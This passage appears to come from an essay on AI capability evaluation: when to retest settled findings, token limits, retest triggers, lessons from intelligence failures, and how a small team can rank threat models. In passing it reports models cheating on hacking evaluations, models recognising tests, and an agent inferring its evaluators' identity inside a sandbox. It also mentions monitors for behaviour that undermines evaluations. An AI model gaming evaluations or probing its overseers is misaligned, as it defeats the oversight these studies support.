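A negative finding can also go out of date without a new model, because people find better tools for the old one or let it work longer. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use on each attempt. In hacking tests, raising the limit used to make little difference, since many models soon got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released around November 2025, which could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

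AISI later estimated that the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks about two hours long when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks about 14 hours long when limited to 50 million. Models completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, only when AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

An attacker may be able to afford a higher token limit per run than an evaluator can. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, and none cost as much as $60. At the average price, an evaluator who runs 100 tasks ten times each will spend $10,000, but an attacker may need only one success at one task. As tokens get cheaper, more people can afford the long runs that the evaluator left out. Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI.

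A low token limit can also make progress look slower than it is. AISI found that the trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who based λ on results at the lower limit would retest too late.

Extra tokens don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model's score levelled off within the usual token limit. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Token limits may therefore matter less in tests of advice about laboratory work than in tests of hacking, but evaluators have misjudged this before. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* recounts that the team behind RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, expected the scores of much older models to level off and kept finding that they hadn't.

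The simplest precaution is to raise the limit until the score stops rising. If the evaluator can't do that, she should report the limit with the result and treat the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Choosing a retest trigger

A retest trigger is a date or event, chosen in advance, that reopens a question the evaluator had closed. Retesting every new model would be the most cautious choice, but few teams could keep up. METR's time-horizon tests are largely automated and still take at least one to two weeks per model. In May 2026, METR had no estimate for several recent models, including GPT-5.5.

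A fixed interval is the easiest trigger to plan around. Anthropic's original policy required an evaluation every three months, to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning. It also required one after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods. In 2024 Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company said the shorter interval had made its teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. Its current policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months.

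Whether a six-month interval is reasonable depends on how fast models are changing. In the earlier example, the probability of danger after six months is 3.9%, and a retest is worth 0.9 units, less than half its cost of 2. If λ doubles, the probability is 6.8% and the retest is worth 3.0 units, more than its cost. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts six months for now, but argues that evaluators should be uncomfortable with it once models are closer to being dangerous. Testing the final version before release would be safer, but it would delay the release and tempt the developer to rush the test.

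The wording of the rule can also delay a new assessment. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed since the last full assessment. If it checked every two months, it could check at five and a half months, find that nothing was due, and not check again until seven and a half.

A trigger based on computing growth goes off sooner when development speeds up. Anthropic's rough figures from 2024 were that the computing used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms added the equivalent of another 2.8-fold, which makes nearly 12-fold growth in effective compute. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes just under seven months, so the two triggers would have gone off at about the same time. If a year's growth took only six months, the computing trigger would go off in less than three and a half months, while the calendar trigger's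 timing would stay the same. But developers have to infer effective compute from noisy test scores, and the measure can miss improvements made after training, such as better tools or a larger token budget.

An evaluator can also run a cheap test on every new model and run the expensive one only when the score exceeds a threshold set in advance. In biology, the cheap test could be the questions on which the 2025 models misled Active Site's participants. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so they might already score above the threshold. If they do, a new trial would be useful to anyone who relied on the old result to leave a model without safeguards. The evaluator has to retire a cheap test once nearly every model passes it, because it no longer helps decide which models need the expensive test.

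Real-world incidents can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, but by then people have already been exposed. AISI reconsidered giving agents open internet access only after its July incident. If it had agreed in advance to review that decision whenever hacking scores rose by a certain amount, it might have reconsidered before the incident. A lack of incidents is also weak evidence of safety if few people have tried to misuse a model or if nobody would notice the misuse.

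Even a well-timed retest may miss a new ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how far an AI system can pass a danger threshold before tests detect it. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and give every level of danger u a sensitivity r(u), the rate at which the tests detect a system that has reached it. If the threshold is y\* and the system has reached level y, the probability that the tests show it has crossed the threshold is:

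P(detected) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y\* to y

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes 1 − e^(−k(y − y\*)). Just past the threshold, detection is very unlikely. If danger is measured in months of progress and k is 0.5, the chance of detection reaches 50% after 1.4 months of further progress and 95% after six. Where there are no tests, r is zero and a system can keep advancing without anyone noticing, as it could have above 30 hours on METR's old tasks. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend building some tests well beyond current systems' abilities, as well as some close to them. The model assumes that a single scale can rank all dangers and that a test never flags an ability the system lacks, so it is better for comparing testing plans than for predicting actual delays.

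*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) finds, in simulations based on METR's data, that current practice risks substantial delays when budgets are tight. Bova recommends wider use of METR's method of fitting a curve to the results, because it reduces the delay. The wide interval for Opus 4.6 shows that this method also needs tasks that the models can't yet do.

Luca Righetti, in his essay for METR, proposes that evaluators run large trials with human participants about twice a year, testing several models together, and use cheaper written tests for each model released in between. The trials would show whether the written tests still tracked real ability. If a decision needed constant evidence, evaluators could keep one trial going and recruit new participants as models came out.

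Righetti limits this proposal to releases the developer can partly reverse. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't tighten the safeguards afterwards, so it should retest before the release if a result could change its decision, no matter how recently somebody tested the previous model.

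## What intelligence services do about questions they consider settled

Evaluators who name in advance the event that will reopen a question are using a method that military intelligence analysts have used since early in the Cold War. Intelligence services can't watch everything, so they rank their questions and spend little effort on the low-ranked ones. They sometimes get a settled question badly wrong, and official inquiries have examined two of these failures in far more detail than anyone has examined a mistake in AI testing.

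### How a topic gains or loses priority

U.S. intelligence agencies collect information according to a ranked list of officials' needs, called the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. It dates from a directive that President George W. Bush signed in February 2003, according to the NSA's *NIPF–What Is It and What Does It MEAN for Intelligence Community Priorities?* (2003). The Federation of American Scientists calls it perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing American intelligence in *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*.

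The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the procedure for setting intelligence priorities in Intelligence Community Directive 204, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, last revised in January 2021. The president and the national security advisor choose the top priorities. Cabinet secretaries and heads of agencies explain what else they need to know. For each topic, a senior specialist weighs the competing requests and recommends a priority, and the director approves the result. Requests for collection carry the same codes as the priorities they serve, so ODNI can check afterwards how much work each priority received.

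Only the director can change a priority, either on orders from the president or the national security advisor, after a routine review, or at any time to deal with an emerging issue. The White House's 2022 *National Security Memorandum on the President's Intelligence Priorities* called for a review at least every two years. Agency heads and the managers responsible for each subject can propose changes, including "areas for de-emphasis". The system therefore has a formal way to demote a topic, which few AI evaluators have. But a manager who proposes a demotion in her own area is offering to give up resources, so such proposals are probably rarer than they should be.

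A topic can gain priority without becoming more uncertain. In May 2025 the director's office sent the agencies a "collection emphasis message" about Greenland, according to The Week's *Denmark to grill US envoy on Greenland spying report*. Officials told The New York Times, in *Intelligence agencies increase focus on Greenland, US officials say* (2025), that President Trump's interest in acquiring the island had spurred the extra work. Information about Greenland had become more valuable because Trump was considering a decision that depended on it.

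Lowering a question's priority can be hard to reverse. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department, ordered cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritise the defence of elections. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense* that the administration had by then dismantled or reorganised offices that tracked foreign influence. An order can restore a priority in a day, but hiring specialists again takes much longer. An evaluator who closes a question should therefore keep the test materials and at least one person who knows how to use them.

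Under Directive 204, agencies propose priorities according to what officials need and what the agencies don't yet know. The second criterion matters because a very important topic can have few gaps in knowledge left. But if ODNI later judges an agency by how many reports it produced on a priority, the agency can do well by writing more about a subject it already understands. An AI evaluator creates the same incentive for herself if she reports how many tests she ran but not what anyone did with the results.

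### When more information only adds confidence

Those extra reports may do some harm. The best-known evidence is a horse-racing study that the psychologist Paul Slovic described in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk to investment researchers, while his institute was still running the study. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who wrote about how analysts think, later described it for intelligence readers in the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999).

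Eight expert handicappers, people who predict horse races, looked at a list of 88 facts from a typical racing chart, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record. Each picked the five facts he would most want to know, and then the 10, 20 and 40. Using his five facts, he ranked the top five horses in each of 40 past races, from which the researchers had removed all names, and gave his confidence as a percentage. He then did the same with 10, 20 and 40 facts.

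According to Collins, in *Additional information*, the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time with five facts and expected to be right 19% of the time. Guessing would have been right 10% of the time, since each race had ten horses. With 40 facts they were still right 17% of the time, but they expected to be right more than 30% of the time. Three of the eight became less accurate as they learned more, two improved, and three stayed about the same. When they judged a race a second time, they also changed their rankings more if they had more facts, according to an extract from the talk in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020).

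Misplaced confidence can turn a good decision into a bad one. Suppose a bookmaker offers 4 to 1 on a horse, so a bet makes money on average only if the horse has more than a 20% chance of winning. A handicapper who puts the chance at 19% doesn't bet. If new evidence raises his estimate to 30% he does, and if the true chance is still 17%, he loses an average of 15p per pound staked (0.17 × 4 − 0.83). Good's theorem, which rules out harm from free evidence, doesn't protect him because it assumes that people update their beliefs correctly.

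This is a small study to rely on so heavily. Slovic never published it as a full paper, as far as Heuer's references show. Eight people and 40 races give 320 predictions at each level, and even if those were independent, the 95% interval around 17% would run from about 13% to 21%. The study could therefore have missed a modest gain in accuracy, although the rise in confidence is too large for chance to explain. Each handicapper also saw his best five facts first, so the later ones were bound to help less. He always went from few facts to many, so some of his confidence may have come from seeing the same race for the fourth time.

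Later experiments had mostly similar results. In the three studies in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008), confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), basketball fans who knew the teams' names earned less from their bets than fans who saw only statistics, but still believed the names had helped. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) found what its title states, and another team replicated one of its results in 2024.

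There is also good evidence that gathering more information helps. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, argue that errors often come from collecting too little, and in their studies people who kept looking for information made better estimates. In a forecasting tournament that American intelligence funded, accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate as news came in, and forecasters were only slightly overconfident. Much of the disagreement probably arises because those forecasters were receiving news about events that were still unfolding, while the handicappers were getting more detail about a fixed situation.

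Heuer draws a similar distinction. An analyst's accuracy improves little with more detail about factors she already considers, or with facts about factors that hardly matter. Most of what analysts read is of these two kinds, and its sheer volume makes them more confident. Her judgement does improve when she gets a correction to a factor that matters, or evidence that she has misunderstood which factors matter or how they fit together. For an AI evaluator, a sixth written biology test that a model passes only adds detail about a factor already considered. The discovery that novices in Active Site's trial had often failed at planning, and not only at lab work, is evidence of a misunderstanding about which factors matter or how they fit together.

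Heuer also objected to the popular idea that intelligence is a mosaic, in which enough small pieces will eventually show the picture. Analysts tend to form a picture first and then find pieces that fit. He preferred to compare the analyst to a doctor, who thinks of several illnesses that could explain the symptoms and then orders tests to tell them apart.

Overconfidence of this kind seems common among officials and fairly easy to reduce. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), an article based on some 2,000 national security officials, two minutes of training reduced it significantly. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) suggest recording a settled judgement more carefully by separating its probability from the analyst's confidence in it. They split that confidence into how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how far new information could move the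 estimate. The last part is close to what Askell calls resilience, and an evaluator needs it to decide whether to stop measuring. A developer learns much more from "95% likely, and no test we could run this year would take it below 80%" than from "high confidence".

### Watching for signs of a mistake

Even a well-founded judgement can go out of date, and an agency that has moved its analysts to other questions needs a way to notice. Agencies usually keep a list of warning indicators, which are observable signs, chosen in advance, that would suggest the judgement is wrong. Cynthia Grabo, who spent most of her career as an American warning analyst, wrote the standard account. It began as a classified handbook in the early 1970s, and an unclassified version came out in 2002 as *Anticipating Surprise*.

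Grabo defines an indicator as a step that an adversary might take to prepare for war, such as calling up reservists, moving ammunition forward or sending diplomats' families home, and an indication as evidence that the adversary is taking that step. Analysts draw their list of indicators from the general logic of preparing for war, what they know of the adversary's military doctrine, and how it behaved in earlier crises. Most of the signs, if they appear, will be in reports that someone is already collecting, so watching for them takes far less work than studying the country in full.

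A good indicator is likely to appear if the settled judgement is wrong and unlikely to appear if it is right. Suppose analysts are 98% sure that a country won't attack, and they watch for five signs. Each sign has a 60% chance of appearing in the month before an attack, and a 5% chance of appearing in a quiet month for innocent reasons. If the signs are independent, an analyst who reopens the question at the first sign will have a false alarm in 23% of quiet months. If she waits for two signs, she will have a false alarm in only 2.3% of quiet months and still catch 91% of attacks. Seeing two or more signs would raise her estimate of the chance of an attack from 2% to about 45%.

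An indicator can be useful even when it is far from conclusive. It would seldom justify going to a war footing at once, but it can justify assigning people to the question again.

Grabo did not think anyone could arrive at a warning just by adding up ticks on a list. A sign may be missing because nobody was in a position to see it. The calculation above also depends heavily on the signs being independent, but a large military exercise can call up reservists, move ammunition and bring bridging equipment to a river in the same week, all for innocent reasons.

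### Egypt's autumn exercise

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israel's military intelligence service, Aman, had rated war improbable as late as the day before. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed an assumption that Israelis came to call "the concept". The assumption was that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft to strike deep into Israel and disable Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

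Aman based this assumption on high-quality intelligence about what Egypt's leaders thought they needed. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the long-range aircraft, and Aman did not properly re-examine its assumption. In effect, it was watching a single indicator, the arrival of those aircraft, which Sadat's decision had made irrelevant.

There were many other signs. Egypt massed troops and bridging equipment along the Suez Canal, Syria reinforced its front line, and on 4 October the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of both countries. Aman attributed the Egyptian build-up to an annual exercise and the Syrian one to fear of an Israeli attack, since Israel had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft in September. Both explanations were plausible. Egypt had held such exercises before, and when Israel raised its readiness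 for war earlier in 1973, Aman had said that war was unlikely and seemed to have been right when none came.

The Egyptian exercise explained several signs at once, so together they were weaker evidence than their number suggested. The Soviet evacuation should have counted for more, because an Egyptian exercise doesn't explain why Soviet families would leave Damascus. Aman's analysts also reasoned in a circle. They interpreted each sign by assuming the concept was correct, when they should have been using the signs to test it.

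Some people in the system read the signs correctly. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Israel's Southern Command, wrote on 1 and 3 October that the exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass the papers on. Aman alone produced the national estimate, and its director, Eli Zeira, was among the firmest believers in the concept. Israel also had special listening devices in Egypt for such a crisis. According to testimony that Israel later declassified, Zeira left them largely unused because he feared exposing them, while his superiors thought they were running.

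The commission recommended Zeira's removal. It also wanted the Foreign Ministry and Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, to do more of their own assessments, so that Aman would no longer have a monopoly. Aman set up a small unit to argue against prevailing views.

A list of signs is therefore of little use unless its owner is someone who did not make the original judgement and can reopen the question without permission from whoever did. AISI's open internet access is a similar case on a smaller scale, because the people who had accepted the risk were also the ones who would have had to notice that it had grown. The list's owner also has to be able to speak up without losing her job. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that American analysts are now learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances to keep quiet, which would weaken any list of indicators they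 keep.

The decisions of 1973 were harder than they look in hindsight. If Israel had called up its reserves at every sign of war, it would have worn out its army and its economy. But switching on the listening devices or forwarding a lieutenant's paper would have been a small burden by comparison, and either would have been enough for Aman to reopen the question.

### One informant and a hundred reports

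In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake when their National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement written in under three weeks, concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no such programmes and no stockpiles beyond some old, degraded munitions. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported on the failure in 2004, and a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb did so in 2005.

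The agencies last had good information about Iraq's weapons in the 1990s. United Nations inspectors left in December 1998, and the Senate committee found that after that date American intelligence had no human sources inside Iraq reporting on these weapons. Analysts fell back on their earlier beliefs and came to want proof that the weapons were gone. They knew that Iraq had once had the weapons and had lied about them, and they remembered that their predecessors had underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

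The committee also criticised what it called layering, in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the old doubts forward. If three judgements each have an 80% chance of being right when the one before is right, the last has a 51% chance. An analyst who treats the first two as facts will report 80%.

Extra collection may have misled analysts about Iraq's chemical weapons. They concluded that Iraq was making them again partly because suspicious truck traffic at munitions depots seemed to have increased. The Silberman-Robb commission found that satellites had also been photographing those depots more often, which may explain the apparent increase. An AI evaluator who doubles the number of test runs and then reports that a model misbehaved twice as many times makes the same mistake, though hers is easier to spot.

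For biological weapons, the agencies relied mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who made up an account of mobile laboratories for producing germs. German intelligence handled him and did not let the Americans question him directly. His account reached Washington in about a hundred separate reports. A few other sources seemed to support him. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of them a fabricator, but that source's information still went into the estimate because nobody had withdrawn the original report.

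A hundred reports from one person can show that his story is consistent, but they are weak evidence that it is true. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the laboratories exist, and that a source is three times as likely to report them if they do. Five reports from five unconnected people would raise her estimate to 99.6%, but five from one man repeating himself should raise it only to 75%.

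| Reports of the laboratories | Odds, starting from 1 to 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Five reports, one origin | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Five reports, two origins | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Five reports, five origins | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |

Before an evaluator treats a risk as settled because many documents agree, she should trace each one to its origin. AI documents often share origins. Several developers may use the same public question set, and a flaw in it would affect all their results. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 relies on its assessment of Mythos 5.1, so the two system cards amount to little more than one piece of evidence on whether Anthropic's models can replace rare experts.

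Better intelligence might not have prevented the war. The Silberman-Robb commission had no mandate to examine how policymakers used the intelligence they received. Paul Pillar, who then oversaw American intelligence assessments of the Middle East, wrote in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. If he is right, collecting more intelligence on Iraqi weapons was of little use for that decision. It could still have been very useful to the members of Congress who voted on the war and the allied governments that had to decide whether to join it. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles before the invasion, but the agencies did not revise their estimate.

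### How far the comparison holds for AI

Intelligence services study people who want to mislead them. Egypt had held so many exercises along the canal that another one hardly stood out, and it worked to make the last one look routine. A government that learns which signs its enemy is watching can hide them, so services keep their indicator lists secret. AI models don't usually try to hide their abilities, although models that recognise tests are a partial exception, so an evaluator can publish most of her indicators and let other laboratories watch for them too. But people trying to get round a model's safeguards would soon avoid the exact patterns its monitors look for if they knew them, so it makes sense for developers to keep those patterns secret.

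AI evaluators also have an advantage over Grabo's colleagues, who couldn't rerun September 1973 to find out how often a given set of signs leads to war. An evaluator can test proposed indicators on twenty older models whose abilities she already knows, count the false alarms and misses, and discard the indicators that don't work. She can also record how her own settled judgements turn out, since the next generation of models will often prove them right or wrong within months. Heuer complained that intelligence analysts rarely get such feedback, and that even when an event turns out as they predicted, they often can't tell whether they had the right reasons.

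Evaluators also usually have more time than intelligence services. A service that missed the signs on 5 October 1973 had lost its chance to warn by the next afternoon. An evaluator faces such a deadline only with open-weight models, since a warning about a closed model can still be useful a few weeks late.

The practice of ranking questions transfers least well to evaluators. American intelligence serves a president, a cabinet, military commanders and Congress, who may settle a question at different times. The priorities framework handles this by keeping a subject on the list at a low priority, and one official has the authority to decide between rival claims. A developer's testing team mostly serves one company and can drop a question once the company has decided it. AISI, like an intelligence service, has many readers, so it has more reason than a developer's team to keep a small watch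 on subjects it has closed.

But nobody ranks priorities for AI evaluation as a whole. AISI, METR and three developers could each reasonably conclude that a risk no longer deserves their own time, and all five could stop watching it in the same year, each assuming that another was still looking. They could prevent this without a director of national intelligence if whoever drops a question announces it, publishes the signs that would justify reopening it, and asks one named organisation to watch for them.

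## How a small team can divide its time between threat models

Nobody ranks priorities for the whole field, so each team has to rank its own. A team of five might have a dozen threat models on its list and time for two or three proper studies a quarter. It can estimate how much each study would help the decision it informs, divide that by the number of weeks the study would take, and spend the next week on the study with the highest result.

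A team usually learns more in its first weeks on a question than in later ones, so the ranking of questions will change as it works. If people can move freely between questions, the team keeps moving them to the top-ranked one until another week would be worth the same on every question. The team stops when the budget runs out, or sooner if another week on even the best question would be worth less than that week's pay and computing costs.

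### Three risks and one team

Suppose a team is considering three risks. For each, the safeguard costs 10 units (£1 million) and works perfectly. The team's test for each risk flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Risk A is 95% likely to be real and would cause a loss of 100 units. Risk B would cause the same loss but is only 10% likely. Risk C is 2% likely and would cause a loss of 1,000, so the threshold for using its safeguard is 1%.

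| Risk | Chance it is real | Loss | Action threshold | EVSI | Weeks needed | Value per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 100 | 10% | 0 | Any | 0 |
| B | 10% | 100 | 10% | 5.4 | 9 | 0.60 |
| C | 2% | 1,000 | 1% | 3.88 | 4 | 0.97 |

No test result can change the decision on A. For C, the developer would use the safeguard if nobody ran a test, but a clean result would lower the chance of danger to 0.5%, low enough to go without the safeguard. The team should therefore study C first, then B, and give A no time. If it had ranked the risks by expected harm without safeguards, A would have come first, at 95 units against 20 for C and 10 for B.

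Ranking studies by value per week can lead to a poor choice when the team can't do part of a study. If the team has only nine weeks and starts with C, it has too little time left for B and gains 3.88 units, when B alone would have gained 5.4. C is still the better choice if the team can spend the other five weeks on something worth at least 0.3 units a week. When the list is short, the team can easily write out the combinations that fit and pick the best.

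The team also has to redo the ranking after each result. Suppose C's test comes back clean and a repeat would take only two weeks because the materials now exist. If the repeat doesn't share the first test's blind spots, it is worth 2.0 units, or about 1.0 a week, so it should come before B. If the first test had flagged the model, one repeat could not have changed the decision, so the team would have moved on to B.

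### Influence, duplication and staff

The figures in the table apply only if the developer acts on the result. Suppose the team puts the chance of that at 90% for B, because the developer asked for the study, and at 50% for C, because a department that didn't ask for the study controls the safeguard. The team multiplies each value by the chance of action, since a result that everyone ignores has no value. C falls to 0.49 a week and B to 0.54, so B now comes first. This order depends on guesses about whether the developer will act, so the team would do well to talk to both departments before committing nine weeks to either study.

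An evaluator can also lose access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share theirs. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and it took AISI 17 days to regain access. A study that depends on early access is therefore slightly less valuable than it looks, and a study of models already on sale is less risky.

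A study is also worth less if someone else would do it anyway, but how much less varies. If another evaluator is certain to run the same test on B, a second test adds nothing, as in the earlier example with two tests. A second test on C would still be worth 1.6 units, or 0.4 a week if it takes four weeks, because the developer could require two clean results before going without the safeguard.

The team needs to know who else is working on a question. Anthropic alone has given a METR team employee-like access, uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is talking to several other organisations, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Government institutes have an international network with ten members, including Kenya and the European Union, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*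 (2026). Two evaluators can also share a job, as AISI and its American counterpart did in July 2026 when they published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

When a study informs several decisions, the team can add up its value to each. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a better way to detect cheating would improve every later test. If such a study took six weeks and added 0.8 units to each of five decisions, it would be worth 0.67 units a week. That is more than B, even though the study might not rank first for any single threat model. Other teams may also benefit. METR published a collection of examples of AI behaviour that undermines evaluations, and AISI used it to test how reliably various monitors detect such behaviour.

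Long set-up times favour finishing what the team has begun. If the first six of B's nine weeks go on recruiting people and building the test, the remaining three are worth 1.8 units each, and a new idea would have to be very good to justify an interruption. But if another laboratory publishes a convincing answer in week seven, the remaining work may be worth nothing, and finishing it would not recover the six weeks already spent.

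The calculation so far has treated the five people as interchangeable, but they seldom are. Suppose the team has one virologist, and C needs her for all four weeks while B needs her for only two of its nine weeks. C is worth 0.97 per week of her time, and B is worth 2.7. If her availability is what limits the team, B should come first. A small team should usually rank its studies by their value per week of its scarcest specialist's time.

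### What the mathematics of search can add

Mathematicians have studied this type of problem for decades. According to the statistician Peter Whittle, one version absorbed Allied scientists so much during the Second World War that somebody suggested dropping it on Germany as sabotage.

The economist Martin Weitzman solved a fairly simple version in 1979. Someone wants the best of several options and has to pay to inspect each one. Weitzman gives each option a reservation value z, which solves

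c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here c is the cost of inspecting the option and x is its unknown value. She inspects the options in order of z, highest first, and stops when the best value she has found is at least the highest remaining z.

An evaluator could use this rule to choose one of several filters to recommend. Suppose filter X takes 1 unit of effort to test and is equally likely to be worth 6 or 10 units. Filter Y takes 2 units to test, and has a 20% chance of being worth 20 but is otherwise worthless. X has a z of 8 and Y has a z of 10, so the evaluator should test Y first, even though X is worth twice as much on average. If Y works, she doesn't need to test X, and if Y fails, she can fall back on X. After subtracting the effort of testing, this order gains 7.6 units on average, compared with 7.4 for starting with X. Weitzman's rule is less suitable for choosing between risks, because a developer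 has to deal with all the serious ones and can't choose only one.

When gains add up from one project to the next, the better model is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from a gambler choosing between slot machines. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins proved that she can calculate an index for each machine separately and always play the one with the highest. For a research project, the Gittins index is

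G = max over τ of E[Σ βᵗrₜ] / E[Σ βᵗ]

The sums run over the weeks t before the team stops, rₜ is the value gained in week t, β is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later weeks, and τ is the rule for when to stop. The index is therefore the best value per week that the team can get from the project if it is free to stop at any point.

This matters most for exploratory work. Suppose a two-week pilot on a threat nobody has examined has a 10% chance of showing that a four-week study is worth doing, and that study would be worth 20 units. The pilot alone changes no decision, so its EVSI is zero. But on average, the pilot and the possible follow-up study gain 2 units in 2.4 weeks, or 0.83 units a week ignoring discounting. The team should therefore do the pilot after C and before B.

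Gittins's proof requires that a project stay the same while nobody works on it, but AI risks can change in the meantime. In 1988 Whittle analyzed projects that change on their own, which he called restless bandits. He imagined paying the team for each week it leaves a project alone. The project's index is the payment that would make leaving it alone as good as working on it.

The index of a closed question can then rise while the team leaves it alone. In the earlier example, a test left a 1% chance that models had a dangerous ability, and the ability appears at a rate of 0.5% a month. If a retest takes two weeks, it is worth nothing today, about 0.45 units a week after six months and 1.5 after a year. After about seven months, it is worth more per week than B. Value per week only roughly approximates Whittle's index, but a team that assumed nothing changed would have kept valuing the retest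 at zero.

Whittle's rule is an approximation. Richard Weber and Gideon Weiss showed in 1990 that under certain conditions it becomes close to optimal when there are many projects and many workers, and later work showed that finding the exact optimum is intractable in general. A team of five people with a dozen questions has too few of both, and several of the rule's other assumptions fail too. The team can't switch from biology to hacking without a long delay. The projects aren't independent, since a discovery about hacking may change what the team thinks about sabotage. New threats also appear, and nobody knows the probabilities the rule requires.

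The team should therefore trust large differences in the ranking and ignore small ones. Slightly different guesses could easily erase the gap between C at 0.97 and B at 0.60. The zero for A is much less sensitive to the guesses, because with this test A would score zero at any starting probability above 31%.

### A working portfolio

A small team will probably find it more practical to split each quarter in advance and use the ranking within that split. It might give ten of the 13 weeks to full studies of risks near an action threshold, one to quick watch tests on closed questions, and two to threats that nobody has examined. With the three risks above, the team would finish C, spend six weeks on B, and complete B early in the next quarter. If the decision on B is due before then, the team should start with B.

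A watch test is a short automated test that the team runs on each new leading model. If a model reaches a set score, the team reopens the question. These tests are for questions the team closed because a model couldn't do something, so A doesn't need one. If a watch test regularly takes more than a day or two, the team should treat it as a study and weigh it against the other studies when dividing its time.

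The reserve is for work that can't sensibly be ranked yet, such as reading incident reports, checking old transcripts for odd behaviour, and trying things out. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed-off part of its research platform to see what it could find out. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. These results matter to anyone who relies on models not knowing where they are, but it would have been hard to put a useful probability on any of them beforehand.

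At the end of each pilot, the team should write a page on whose decision the threat could affect and what finding would change that decision. If the team can fill in that page, it ranks the threat against the others. If nobody can think of a decision, the team files the notes and moves on.

### How large the reserve should be

When a team reserves time for exploration, it gives up the value of the full study it delays. Studying B is worth 0.6 units a week, so two weeks of exploration give up at most 1.2 units, or £120,000. If the team had already settled B and its next-best study were worth only 0.1 units a week, it would give up 0.2 units. The team should therefore reserve more time for exploration as it settles known questions. Many teams will be tempted to repeat familiar tests when they run out of good questions, because those tests are ready to run.

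The benefit is much harder to estimate. In the pilot example, exploration beats B if the chance of finding something worth a full study is above about 7%. Nobody can tell in advance whether the true chance is 5% or 10%, and at 5% B would be the better choice. The value of a discovery, 20 units, is also a guess, and it may be an average across discoveries that are mostly worth little and occasionally worth hundreds.

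A team would take too long to build a useful track record of pilots. At one two-week pilot a quarter, ten pilots would take two and a half years. Even if all ten found nothing, the true rate at which pilots find something could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as for a model that has failed every time. By then the models would have changed so much that the old rate might not apply.

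Even a well-known threat can lack the numbers the formula needs. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether more capable AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. An evaluator who doesn't know a test's detection rate can't calculate its EVSI, and if she guesses 80%, she may badly overestimate it. The team should therefore use some of its reserve for well-known threats that nobody can yet measure.

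The reserve should be large enough to cover one real pilot a quarter, which at two weeks is about 15% of the team's time. If the team spreads those hours over scattered afternoons, urgent work will probably displace them. The reserve is too large if it delays a full study past the decision the study was meant to inform. For five people, two or three weeks a quarter seems reasonable, but no calculation can settle the amount, and someone who thinks the worst dangers are still unknown could defend twice that.

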